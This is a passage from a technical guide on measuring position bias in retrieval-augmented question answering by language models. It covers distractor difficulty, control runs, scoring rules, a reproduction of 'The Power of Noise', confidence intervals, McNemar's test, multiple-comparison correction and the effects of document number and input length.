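Outdated and ambiguous answers, such as Robert Griffin III's team in the 2023 data, may also affect the shape of the curve, since moving the gold document changes whether a conflicting answer appears before or after it. The tester should use documents from a known date, list every acceptable answer, and remove questions on which the documents disagree.

### Distractors

Random distractors are easy to collect and rarely contain the answer. They test whether a model can find a document clearly about the right subject. Retrieved distractors are closer to what a working system would put in the prompt, but they vary a lot in difficulty. Two passages about the same singer may differ greatly in how likely they are to produce a wrong answer.

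Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a way to measure this. They show a model the question and one passage that does not contain the answer, and tell it to answer from the passage or else to output "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect of the passage is one minus the probability that the model abstains:

distracting effect = 1 − P(model abstains | question, passage)

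A value near 0 means that the model almost always treats the passage as useless, and a value near 1 means that it almost always answers anyway. The measurement takes little compute because the tester can read the probability directly from the model without generating a response. However, a model may ignore the instruction and answer from memory, so Amiraz and colleagues use the measurement to rank passages for the same question rather than as an absolute score.

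A passage counts as a hard distractor if its distracting effect is above 0.8 and as a weak one if it is below 0.2. To test whether this measure predicts real errors, seven models answered questions given a gold passage and one distractor, with scores averaged over both orders of the two passages. Llama-3.2-3B scored 82.6% with the gold passage alone, 79.4% with a weak distractor added and 71.5% with a hard one. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 81.1%, 80.1% and 75.2%. Across the seven models, adding one hard distractor lowered the score by 5.9 to 11.5 points.

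In one of their examples, the question is which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. The hard distractor mentions and corrects the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, although the gold passage was in the prompt. The passage's distracting effect was 1.00 for that model but only 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Distracting effects correlate strongly between models overall, but the effect of a single passage can differ this much, so a tester who calls a distractor "hard" should name the model used to measure it.

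Hard distractors can come from a search engine or from a language model. Amiraz and colleagues found that, among passages without the answer, the ones a retriever ranks highest are on average the most distracting. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write distractors, including passages that are merely on the same topic, passages that deny a wrong answer, and passages that give a wrong answer tentatively. On average, the tentative wrong answers were the most distracting of these and the same-topic passages were the least. For about 48% of the questions, the most distracting passage came from a method other than their best search pipeline.

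Higher-ranked passages tend to be more distracting, so the most distracting passages in the 2023 test were probably near the top of the prompt. A tester can avoid this by shuffling the distractors once for each question and keeping that order for every position of the answer passage.

A string search misses paraphrased answers, so Amiraz and colleagues also ran a model trained to detect whether one text implies another. They removed any passage that implied the statement "the answer to [question] is [answer]".

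### Controls

A position curve is convincing only if the tester can show that the documents affected the answers and that the test itself did not create the effect. The calibration run by Behera and colleagues is a good example. It tested a single transformer on 200 questions with ten documents each. Moving the gold document from the middle to first place raised accuracy by 11.5 points (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 17.5).

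| Control | What the tester does | Result | What a bad result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-gold accuracy | Removes the gold document | 9.5% | If high, the model knows the answers or the distractors contain them |
| Gold-only accuracy | Removes all distractors | 65.0% | If low, the questions, the prompt or the scoring may be at fault |
| Sham gold | Moves a document without the answer as if it were the gold one | Primacy of +0.5 points | If far from zero, something other than the answer's position affects the score |
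| Permuted distractor order | Reorders the distractors | Mean accuracy differs by at most 2.3 points | If large, the distractors' order may explain part of the curve |
| Known effect | Runs a task that should show a position effect | 38 points between the edges and the middle | If near zero, the test can't detect an effect that is there |

Together, these results make it unlikely that the test design caused the 11.5-point difference. The floor and ceiling are 55.5 points apart, so there was plenty of room for a position effect to appear. The sham document produced almost no primacy effect, and reordering the distractors changed accuracy much less than moving the gold document did. The last control used the key-value lookup task from 2023.

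The sham control is weak if the prompt contains no real gold document, because accuracy is then close to the floor in every position and a flat curve is easy to get. A more demanding version would keep the real gold document in a fixed place and move one distractor.

Controls also apply only to the setting in which the tester ran them. Behera and colleagues note that their controls do not cover the larger models in their study. Controls do not make an estimate more precise, either. With 800 questions, the same transformer's primacy was 5.2 points, less than half the calibration figure.

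Bianchi and colleagues took some of their distractors from four search agents and tested each agent's documents separately. If one agent's documents had contained answers, an average over all four might have hidden the problem.

### Scoring rules

Researchers use four main ways to decide whether a response is correct. Exact match requires the response to be identical to an accepted answer, usually after the scorer lowercases both and removes punctuation. Answer inclusion, the rule from the 2023 test, accepts extra words around the answer. Token F1 gives partial credit, calculated as 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the response's words that are in the accepted answer and R is the share of the accepted answer's words that are in the response. The fourth method is to ask a language model to judge.

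Here is how the three mechanical rules score some invented responses when the only accepted answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen":

| Response | Exact match | Token F1 | Answer inclusion | Actually correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | Yes |
| Wilhelm Röntgen | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | Yes |
| Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen won it in 1901 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | Yes |
| It was not Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | No |

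None of the three scoring methods scores all four answers correctly. Token F1 gives the wrong answer in the last row a higher score than the correct answer above it.

The choice of scoring rule can change how far apart two models seem. In the Bangla test with ten passages, GPT-4.1-nano scored 60.6% on exact match and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored 61.6% when the gold passage came first, but Gemini led by 8.9 points on token F1. When the gold passage came last, Gemini led by 12.7 points on exact match and 23.3 on F1. The shape of each model's curve across gold-passage positions differed much less between the two metrics. Gemini probably found the right passage more often than its exact-match scores suggest but worded its answers differently from the reference, though the averages alone can't prove this.

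Names for these rules vary. Amiraz and colleagues describe answer inclusion as a variant of exact match, while Baker and colleagues call it best-subspan accuracy. Two papers that both report "exact match" may therefore have used different rules, so a tester should describe the rule as well as name it.

A model used as a judge can accept "Wilhelm Röntgen" and reject "It was not Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". But Dsouza and colleagues found that their judge sometimes gave the wrong verdict, and that responses with extra detail were harder to check. It could also give different scores to the same response, even with greedy decoding. As with response length, such errors distort the curve most if they vary with position, so a person should check a sample of verdicts from each position without knowing the position.

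### The "Power of Noise" and its reproduction

In 2024, *The Power of Noise* claimed that adding random documents to a prompt can make a model's answers more accurate, with reported gains of up to about 35%. If this were generally true, developers of retrieval systems would have a reason to pad their prompts with irrelevant text. The paper suggested that the extra documents might keep the model's attention from collapsing onto too few tokens.

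*The Powerless Noise* repeated the experiments and at first found the same thing. The prompt contained random Wikipedia passages, then a gold document, then the question. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 56.5% with the gold document alone to 58.7% with 14 random passages, and MPT's rose from 18.1% to 26.8% with six. The gains were larger when the prompt contained retrieved documents instead of a guaranteed gold one. Adding 15 random passages to four retrieved documents raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 26.1%.

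The researchers then looked at the settings. The original prompt told the model to answer in at most five tokens, and to output "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer. The program cut off every response after 15 tokens. It also gave chat models plain text, without the template that marks where the user's message begins and ends. The team changed these settings one at a time (accuracy in percent):

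| Setting | Llama 2, gold only | Llama 2, 14 random added | Llama 3, gold only | Llama 3, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 15-token limit | 60.9 | 61.0 | 14.6 | 67.9 |
| With chat template | 9.1 | 22.9 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| And a 100-token limit | 54.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| And no length instruction or "NO-RES" option | 81.3 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |

Under the original settings, adding random documents raised Llama 3's measured accuracy by 53 points because it made the model less likely to output placeholder text, not because it helped the model read. The gold-only score of 14.6% should have been a warning, since a capable model given only the passage with the answer ought to do far better. When the researchers read the responses, they found that 73.6% consisted of placeholder text, such as a row of underscores, and nearly all of these were wrong.

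The chat template fixed the placeholders but revealed a problem with the 15-token limit. Llama 2 began many responses with a phrase such as "Here is the answer" and reached the limit before giving one. Llama 3's responses were cut short more often when there were more documents, so random documents now appeared to do great harm. With a longer limit and a plainer instruction, both models scored much higher, and adding 14 random documents lowered their scores by about two points.

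Three newer models, Mistral, Falcon3 and Qwen2.5, did not benefit from random documents even under the original settings. The researchers also ruled out the low numerical precision of the original runs as the main cause.

The reproduction refutes only part of the claim. With a different instruction, which asked for short answers and allowed the model to say it was unsure, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.4% when the researchers added 14 random documents. They changed the settings only for prompts with a guaranteed gold document next to the question. The larger gains with retrieved documents appeared under the original settings and may or may not shrink under better ones.

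The same gap affects the study's position results. Under the original settings, which included the 15-token limit and the "NO-RES" option, Llama 2 was tested with 14 random documents. It scored 58.7% with the gold document next to the question, 33.7% with it in the middle and 35.5% with it furthest away. If Llama 2 answered "NO-RES" or ran out of tokens more often when the gold document was far from the question, part of the 25-point difference between the nearest and middle positions comes from the prompt and not from a failure to find the answer. A tester can check for this by counting the truncated, empty and "NO-RES" responses at each position before interpreting the curve.

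## Calculating the size of the bias and its uncertainty

Scoring gives a tester one accuracy figure for each position of the gold document. Most papers then reduce the curve to one or two numbers, often primacy and recency, which compare the ends of the curve with its middle. Two other indices, with A standing for accuracy in percent, are:

- best minus worst = highest A − lowest A
- lost-in-the-middle intensity = primacy + recency if both are above zero, and 0 otherwise

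Veseli, Chibane and colleagues introduced the last of these indices, LiMi, in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025). The table gives all four indices for the 2023 scores with twenty documents, using the tenth position as the middle.

| Model | Primacy | Recency | LiMi | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 22.0 | 9.4 | 31.4 | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 13.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 16.1 |
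| Claude-1.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 1.5 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 4.5 |

LongChat is the least biased of the four models by LiMi but the second most biased by best minus worst. Both figures are correct, because LongChat's accuracy fell once the gold document moved from first position and never recovered. But LiMi is unstable for a curve like this. If LongChat had answered about 11 more of the 2,655 questions correctly with the gold document last, its recency would have been just above zero and its LiMi would have jumped from 0 to 13.4.

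The indices also depend on which position counts as the middle. LongChat did worst when the gold document was fifteenth, and using that position as the middle gives a primacy of 16.1, a recency of 2.5 and a LiMi of 18.6. A tester should therefore choose the middle position before running the test, and publish the accuracy at every position so that readers can calculate any index themselves.

It can also help to divide primacy by the gap between the closed-book and gold-only scores, which is the most that the gold document could add. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, primacy was 22.0 points and the gap was 32.2, giving a ratio of 68%. For LongChat, the ratio was 27%. The ratio is unreliable when the gap is small, because a small error in either score then changes it a lot.

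### Sampling error

A test uses a limited number of questions, and another set of equally good questions would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For answers that are either right or wrong, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is accuracy as a fraction and n is the number of questions. About 95% of the time, the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of such questions. At 50% accuracy, where the error is largest, the formula gives these values in percentage points:

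| Questions | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | ±13.9 |
| 200 | 3.5 | ±6.9 |
| 500 | 2.2 | ±4.4 |
| 800 | 1.8 | ±3.5 |
| 2,655 | 1.0 | ±1.9 |

Halving the error takes four times as many questions. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the formula is wrong for scores with partial credit, such as token F1, and usually overstates their error. The error for those scores is their standard deviation divided by √n.

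The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Five questions about one contract are not independent, because a model that misreads the contract may get all five wrong. Miller found that correcting for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

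Repeated runs of the same question cause the same problem. The General Motors test collected 500 responses per position by running ten questions 50 times each. Treating those responses as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points at 50% accuracy. If the model always gave the same answer to the same question, the true standard error would be about 16 points, because there would be only ten independent observations.

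### Pairing and McNemar's test

Primacy is a difference between two scores, and each score has its own error. If a tester uses different questions at the two positions, the errors combine:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If a tester asks a different set of 200 questions at each of two positions and accuracy is near 50%, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 5 percentage points. Asking the same questions at both positions can make it smaller. Some questions are easy and others hard wherever the gold document is, and this variation cancels out when the tester subtracts one result from the other for each question.

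Here is an invented result for 200 questions:

| | Right with gold tenth | Wrong with gold tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Right with gold first | 90 | 25 |
| Wrong with gold first | 10 | 75 |

Accuracy is 57.5% with the gold document first and 50.0% with it tenth, so primacy is 7.5 points. For 165 of the questions, moving the document made no difference. The other 35 flipped, 25 of them in favour of first place and 10 in favour of tenth. The standard error of the paired difference is

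√((f − d²) / n)

where f is the share of questions that flipped (0.175) and d is the difference in accuracy (0.075). This gives 2.9 points and a 95% interval from 1.8 to 13.2. Without pairing, the interval would run from −2.2 to 17.2, and the same data would leave open whether there was any primacy at all.

McNemar's test uses only the questions that flipped. If position had no effect, flips in the two directions would be equally likely, like heads and tails. The test statistic is the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum:

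z = (25 − 10) / √(25 + 10) = 2.54

A value at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 1.1% of the time (p = 0.011).

Statistical software often offers an exact version of McNemar's test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against it because it misses too many real effects. They recommend the standard version above or a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In 9,595 scenarios with no real effect and up to 100 pairs, the mid-p version's false positive rate never exceeded 5%. The standard version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but was never above 5.4%. For the 35 flips here, the exact version gives p = 0.017 and the mid-p version gives p = 0.011.

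### Resampling whole questions

A tester with more than two positions needs a method that keeps all the results for a question together. For their main test of 800 questions, Behera and colleagues used a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 800 questions at random from the 800, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, take its results at all ten positions as one bundle.
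3. Calculate the position curve, primacy and recency from these bundles.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values as the interval.

Drawing single responses instead of bundles in the bootstrap would lose the benefit of pairing. For a simple difference such as primacy, the formula for the paired standard error gives nearly the same interval as the bootstrap with less computing. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities with no simple formula, such as the difference between two models' primacy after allowing for several questions per document, where the tester draws whole documents with all their questions.

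The interval for the transformer's primacy of 5.2 points was 4 points wide (3.2 to 7.2), compared with 12 points in the calibration run on 200 questions. The later estimate used four times as many questions, which should only halve the width to about 6 points, so the two estimates probably also differ in some other way, such as which positions count as the middle.

The interval accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of prompt. Changing the prompt template lowered the transformer's primacy by 6.5 points, more than the width of the main interval, so an estimate of the model's bias from a single prompt may be much more uncertain than the interval suggests.

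They also set aside 1,855 of the 2,655 questions for later confirmation and have not yet used them. This is good practice for anyone who adjusts the prompt or the definition of the middle after seeing results, because an effect that reappears on new questions is much less likely to result from those adjustments.

### Why best minus worst is too large

If a model has no position bias, its primacy will be above zero in some tests and below zero in others, and will average zero. Best minus worst is never negative, so chance differences between positions will make its average greater than zero.

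*Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()*, a table from the statistics software company Minitab, lists the average gap between the highest and lowest of several independent random values, measured in standard deviations of a single value. Here, that standard deviation is the standard error of one score. The last two columns below convert this gap into percentage points for a model with 50% accuracy and no position bias.

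| Positions tested | Average gap in standard errors | With 200 questions | With 2,655 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.693 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.326 | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 2.704 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.078 | 10.9 | 3.0 |

If a paper tests five positions with 200 questions each, an 8-point gap may therefore be due to chance. The gap expected from chance also grows with the number of positions tested. Liu and colleagues used three positions for ten documents, five for twenty and seven for thirty, so their gaps would widen slightly as documents were added even if the bias stayed the same. With their 2,655 questions, this effect is at most about one point.

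These figures assume that the scores are independent. The gap is smaller when the same questions appear at every position. Five positions and 200 questions would give a gap of about 5 points if the positions agreed as much as they do in the invented example.

This matters for recent models, whose gaps are small. With five positions, 500 questions and independent scores around 90%, chance alone would produce the 3.1-point average gap that Li and colleagues found in English. The noise is probably lower than that because each position used the same questions, but GPT-5.2's 2.1-point gap is still weak evidence of bias.

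LiMi has a milder form of the same fault. With three independent scores and no bias, the middle will be the lowest a third of the time, and LiMi will then be positive, by an average of 0.85 standard errors. That is about 4 points with 100 questions at 50% accuracy. Veseli and colleagues had 100 items in each of their four datasets. Averaging LiMi over datasets and models makes it less noisy but does not remove this excess. They also report primacy and recency separately, and these measures do not have the problem.

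To test whether position matters, a tester can use Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two positions. The tester can also shuffle each question's results among the positions, recalculate the gap between the best and worst positions, and repeat a few thousand times. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, it is convincing evidence that position matters. To estimate the size of the gap, the tester can use half of the questions to find the best and worst positions and the other half to measure the difference between them.

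### How many positions and questions

Three positions are enough to calculate primacy, recency and LiMi, but they can miss the position where the model does worst, as they would have for LongChat. Testing every position takes more responses per question. A total of 3,000 responses covers 1,000 questions at three positions or 300 questions at ten. With the flip rate from the invented example, the standard error of primacy would be about 1.3 points with 1,000 questions and 2.4 points with 300.

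About five positions are a reasonable compromise, and they needn't be evenly spaced. GPT-3.5-Turbo's steepest drop came before fifth place, so testing second place would have revealed more than testing fifteenth.

The number of questions depends on the smallest difference that matters to the tester. Miller's sample-size formula, applied to two positions with one response each, becomes

n = 7.85 × (f − d²) / d²

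This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level. With f = 0.175, as in the invented example, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 130 questions, a 5-point difference about 540, and a 2-point difference about 3,400, more than the whole 2023 question set contains. If only 5% of questions flip, as might happen with a strong recent model, about 970 questions are enough to detect a 2-point difference. A pilot run on about 100 questions gives a rough estimate of f.

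### Repeated runs with random decoding

Many deployed models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the resulting variation into two parts:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from random answers

Averaging several responses to each question reduces only the second part. Adding questions reduces both, so it is better to use a fixed number of responses on new questions as long as the tester has them. When questions are scarce, repeated runs can help a great deal. In Wang's example, HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, and by 8 points with pairing. With both pairing and averaging of repeated answers,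 2 to 4 points is enough.

Wang found that in paired comparisons, randomness in the models' answers usually causes more variation than the choice of questions does. The same is likely true of position tests, since they compare a model with itself on the same questions, though Wang did not test that case.

When each question is run several times, the tester should average its scores at each position, calculate the difference between positions for each question, and find the uncertainty across questions, using either the standard error of the mean difference or a bootstrap over questions. Repeated runs do not replace this step. McNemar's test no longer applies to the averaged scores because it requires a single right or wrong result for each question at each position.

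Greedy decoding removes the randomness in a model's answers, but Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model under greedy decoding, because it changes what the test measures. Suppose an answer is a single token, and moving the gold document to the middle lowers the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.6. Greedy decoding outputs the right token both times and shows no effect. If the probability instead falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and a single wrong token has the rest, greedy decoding switches from the right token to the wrong one, so a drop of 0.1 in probability becomes a drop from 1 to 0 in accuracy. Most published position curves come from greedy decoding, so they may not match what users see from a model that samples its answers.

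A useful check is to run the same position twice and calculate the "primacy" between the two runs. The result should be close to zero, and any difference from zero shows how much randomness remains in the test.

### Comparing two models

If one model has a significant primacy bias and another does not, it doesn't follow that the first is more biased. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives an extreme case in which two identical experiments yield p = 0.005, which most researchers would call strong evidence, and p = 0.2, which they would call none. The estimates are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, but the difference between them is only about 1.1 times its own standard error, so chance could easily explain it. Inferring a difference because one result is significant and the other isn't is a common mistake, even among trained scientists. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences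 in the biological sciences* describes an analysis of 520 neuroscience articles, which found the mistake in about half of those whose design allowed it.

The right quantity is the interaction, which is the difference between the two primacies:

interaction = (A₁(first) − A₁(middle)) − (A₂(first) − A₂(middle))

Behera and colleagues calculated primacy for two state-space models, one of them a hybrid with some attention layers. Primacy was 2.7 points for the hybrid (interval 0.8 to 4.7) and 0.8 points for the pure model (−0.9 to 2.4). Only the hybrid's interval excludes zero, but the interaction, which is the difference between the two estimates, was 1.9 points (−0.6 to 4.4), so the test did not establish that the models differ.

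An interaction, the difference between two models' primacies, combines the errors of both estimates, so detecting one takes roughly twice as many questions as detecting a single primacy of the same size. If the interaction is only half as large as the primacy, it takes about eight times as many.

To show that a model has no bias, the tester should choose in advance a range of differences too small to matter, such as −2 to 2 points, and check that the whole interval lies inside it. A non-significant result is not enough, because a small test can produce one for any model. One of the pure state-space models passes this test, with a primacy of −0.1 and an interval from −1.6 to 1.4.

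### Correcting for many comparisons

Ten positions make 45 pairs. If a tester checks every pair at the 5% level, an average of about two will look significant even when the model has no bias. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive in a group of tests at or below 5%. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. That result and all later ones are treated as not significant. With four p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.040, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two are significant. The third is above its limit, so the fourth is not significant either, although it is below its own limit.

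Behera and colleagues applied this correction within each group of related comparisons, and one result was no longer significant. The hybrid's recency was 2.8 points lower than the pure model's, with an interval from −5.5 to −0.1. That interval just excludes zero, but the corrected p-value was 0.089.

The correction makes every test in the group less likely to detect a real difference, so a small group is better. A tester who decides beforehand to test only primacy and recency has two comparisons to correct for instead of 45. For studies with several language models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one statistical model to all the scores, with a separate term for the difficulty of each question. On six language models and 1,497 shared questions, the analysis supported claims about which model ranked higher only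 after allowing for both pairing and multiple comparisons. The Python library *evalci* (2026) runs paired, grouped and corrected comparisons.

### What to report

For the invented example, a full report of primacy might read: "7.5 points (95% interval 1.8 to 13.2), from 200 questions asked at both positions, of which 25 were answered correctly only with the gold document first and 10 only with it tenth." Readers need the two flip counts to run McNemar's test.

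The same report should give the accuracy at every position tested, the no-gold and gold-only scores, and which position counts as the middle. It should also state how many independent groups the questions form, how many times the model answered each question, what decoding settings were used, and how many comparisons the tester made, including those that found no notable difference. Behera and colleagues also released the raw responses from their main tests. If releasing raw responses isn't possible, a file with one row per question and one column per position lets other researchers calculate a different index or compare another model on the same questions.

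## Adding documents: the effects of number, length and competition

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested models with ten, twenty and thirty documents, placing the gold document at several positions for each number of documents. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The middle position is fifth of ten, tenth of twenty or fifteenth of thirty, and the top row gives accuracy when the model received only the gold document.

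| Documents | Average tokens | Gold first | Gold in the middle | Gold last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| 10 | 1,476 | 76.9 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| 20 | 2,946 | 75.7 | 54.1 | 63.1 |
| 30 | 4,419 | 73.4 | 50.9 | 63.7 |

Going from ten documents to thirty lowered accuracy by 10.1 points when the gold document was in the middle, but by only 3.5 points when it was first. When it was last, accuracy rose by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. A tester who always put the gold document last would have concluded that extra documents did not lower accuracy.

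A tester who kept the answer document in tenth place would have reached the opposite conclusion, because accuracy there fell from 62.5% to 54.1% and then to 50.5% as the list grew from ten documents to thirty. Much of that fall is a position effect, since tenth place is last in a list of ten but only a third of the way through a list of thirty.

The first nine distractors lowered scores more than the next twenty did. With the gold document in the middle, the drops were 27.6 and 10.1 points. One likely reason is that the retriever supplied the distractors in order of relevance, so the later ones were less likely to mislead the model. The later distractors also separated a gold document in last place from the strongest distractors, which may have helped to limit the drop at that position.

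The other models did not all follow GPT-3.5-Turbo. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in points, from ten documents to thirty:

| Model | Gold first | Gold in the middle | Gold last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) | −3.5 | −10.1 | +1.2 |
| Claude-1.3 | −3.8 | −2.6 | +0.2 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | −5.2 | −6.0 | −3.4 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | −8.6 | −7.2 | −5.6 |

For all four models, adding documents reduced performance least when the gold document was last. Only GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance dropped much more with the gold document in the middle than at the start, so the common claim that long lists mainly hurt performance in the middle rests largely on one model.

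*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, by Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, includes a small rerun in which Gemma-3-4B-IT answered 40 questions with the gold document first. The model got 22 right with ten documents, 21 with twenty and 22 with thirty. A test of 40 questions would probably not reveal a loss of 3.5 points, so the result doesn't conflict with the 2023 figures.

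### When a retriever supplies the documents

In a working system, retrieving more documents makes it more likely that one of them contains the answer. The usual measure of this is recall at k, the share of questions for which at least one of the top k documents contains the answer.

Liu and colleagues gave their models the top documents from the same retriever, without adding a gold document. The models' accuracy levelled off long before the retriever's recall did. Using 50 documents instead of 20 raised accuracy by only about 1.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% for Claude-1.3, while making the prompt two and a half times as long.

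More documents can also make answers worse. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) gave four models a growing number of passages from two retrievers. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, while e5 uses a neural network to compare meanings. On questions from Google searches, e5 was the stronger retriever, with a recall at 40 of 0.90 against 0.73 for BM25. Accuracy with e5 passages rose at first and then levelled off or fell sharply, while accuracy with BM25 passages mostly kept rising or fell slightly. The same pattern appeared on PopQA, a second set of questions.

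It may seem odd that the better retriever produced the sharper decline. A little arithmetic shows one reason:

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × g

Here r is recall, a is the reader's accuracy when the answer is in the prompt, and g is its accuracy when the answer is absent. Suppose that going from 20 documents to 50 lowers a from 70% to 65% because of the extra distractors, and that g stays at 15%. These are invented figures for two retrievers:

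| Retriever | Recall, 20 documents | Recall, 50 documents | Accuracy, 20 documents | Accuracy, 50 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 88% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Weak | 50% | 65% | 42.5% | 47.5% |

The longer list lowers the reader's performance by the same amount in both rows. But with the strong retriever, the shorter list already contains most of the answers, so lengthening it raises recall only just enough to keep accuracy from falling.

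Another reason, proposed by Jin and colleagues, is that a stronger retriever also finds more misleading distractors. To test this, they put one gold passage in each prompt and added distractors from different sources. Accuracy generally fell as the number of distractors grew, and it fell further with distractors from e5 than with BM25 or random ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy held up well with random passages but not with retrieved ones. Because every prompt contained the answer, differences in recall can't explain this result. Both reasons probably contribute to the decline in real systems.

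The reader can still be the weak point when a model does its own searching. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) classified the errors of two models that used web search and high reasoning effort. Both models failed significantly more often after retrieval than before or during it, although one error could count in both groups.

### Three changes at once

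Adding a document to a prompt gives the model one more separate source to keep track of, makes the input longer, and adds a passage that might supply a wrong answer. An ordinary test of document count measures all three effects together, so it can't show which one caused a drop in accuracy.

Each cause would need a different remedy. If length is the problem, shorter passages would help. If competition is the problem, a system could keep a long prompt as long as it removed the misleading passages. If the number of sources is the problem, it would be better to take more text from fewer documents.

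Researchers have tried to isolate each effect:

| Effect | What the researchers changed | What they kept the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number | How many documents the text came from | Total length and the approximate position of the evidence |
| Length | The amount of blank or hidden filler | The evidence and the question |
| Competition | How relevant the distractors looked | The number of passages and their approximate length |

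### The number of documents

*More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of documents without changing the length of the prompt. It used 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each question comes with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs. Two to four of these contain the facts needed for the answer, and the rest are distractors on related topics.

The researchers cut the set to 15, 10 and 8 documents, and finally to the two to four supporting documents. Each time they removed a distractor, they made up the lost length by extending the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from the same Wikipedia articles. The supporting facts stayed in roughly the same positions.

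The tests covered a large and a small model from each of three families, Llama-3.1, Qwen2 and Gemma-2. Most models' token F1 scores improved by 5% to 10% on average when they were given fewer documents, though the effect was weaker in the small models. The exception was Qwen2, whose scores hardly changed and were slightly higher with 8 and 10 documents than with other numbers.

The design controls length well, but it doesn't fully separate number from competition. The removed paragraphs were in the dataset because they looked relevant to the question, while the text that replaced them was included only because it was next to another paragraph. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from removing distracting passages rather than from having fewer sources.

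A second experiment in the same study supports this suspicion. When Levy and colleagues used random Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors, the large models did better with more documents. If the number of sources were harmful in itself, random documents should have lowered the scores too. Perhaps the extended text from the supporting articles was more confusing than the random paragraphs that took its place. (Random documents have also seemed helpful in other work because of faulty prompt settings, so this rise needs the same checks.)

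The study is good evidence that splitting a fixed amount of text among more retrieved documents can lower accuracy, but weaker evidence that the number of documents alone causes the drop. It covers only one dataset and at most 20 documents, and the researchers did not vary the prompt or the document order.

### The length of the input

To measure the effect of length, a tester needs filler that can't supply a wrong answer. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems and put filler between the evidence and the question. Most of their experiments used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

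They began with essays as filler. To check whether the models could still find the evidence, they asked each model in a separate run to recite the evidence and question, and counted a recitation as correct only if every token matched. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as well as it did with short inputs, but its accuracy at solving them was 24.2 points lower than without the essays.

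Essays might distract a model even if they contain no plausible answer, so the researchers next used whitespace instead. Adding 30,000 whitespace tokens still lowered accuracy by at least 7 points on every task. On a task that required summing three numbers from a list of 50, Llama's accuracy fell by 48 points.

Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. The tokens still took up space, so the only difference from the short prompt was the distance between the evidence and the question. The table gives accuracy without filler and the change, in points, with 3,750 and 30,000 masked tokens:

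| Task | Llama, no filler | 3,750 | 30,000 | Mistral, no filler | 3,750 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0 | −11.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −5.0 | −34.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 | −1.7 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −2.1 | −15.1 |
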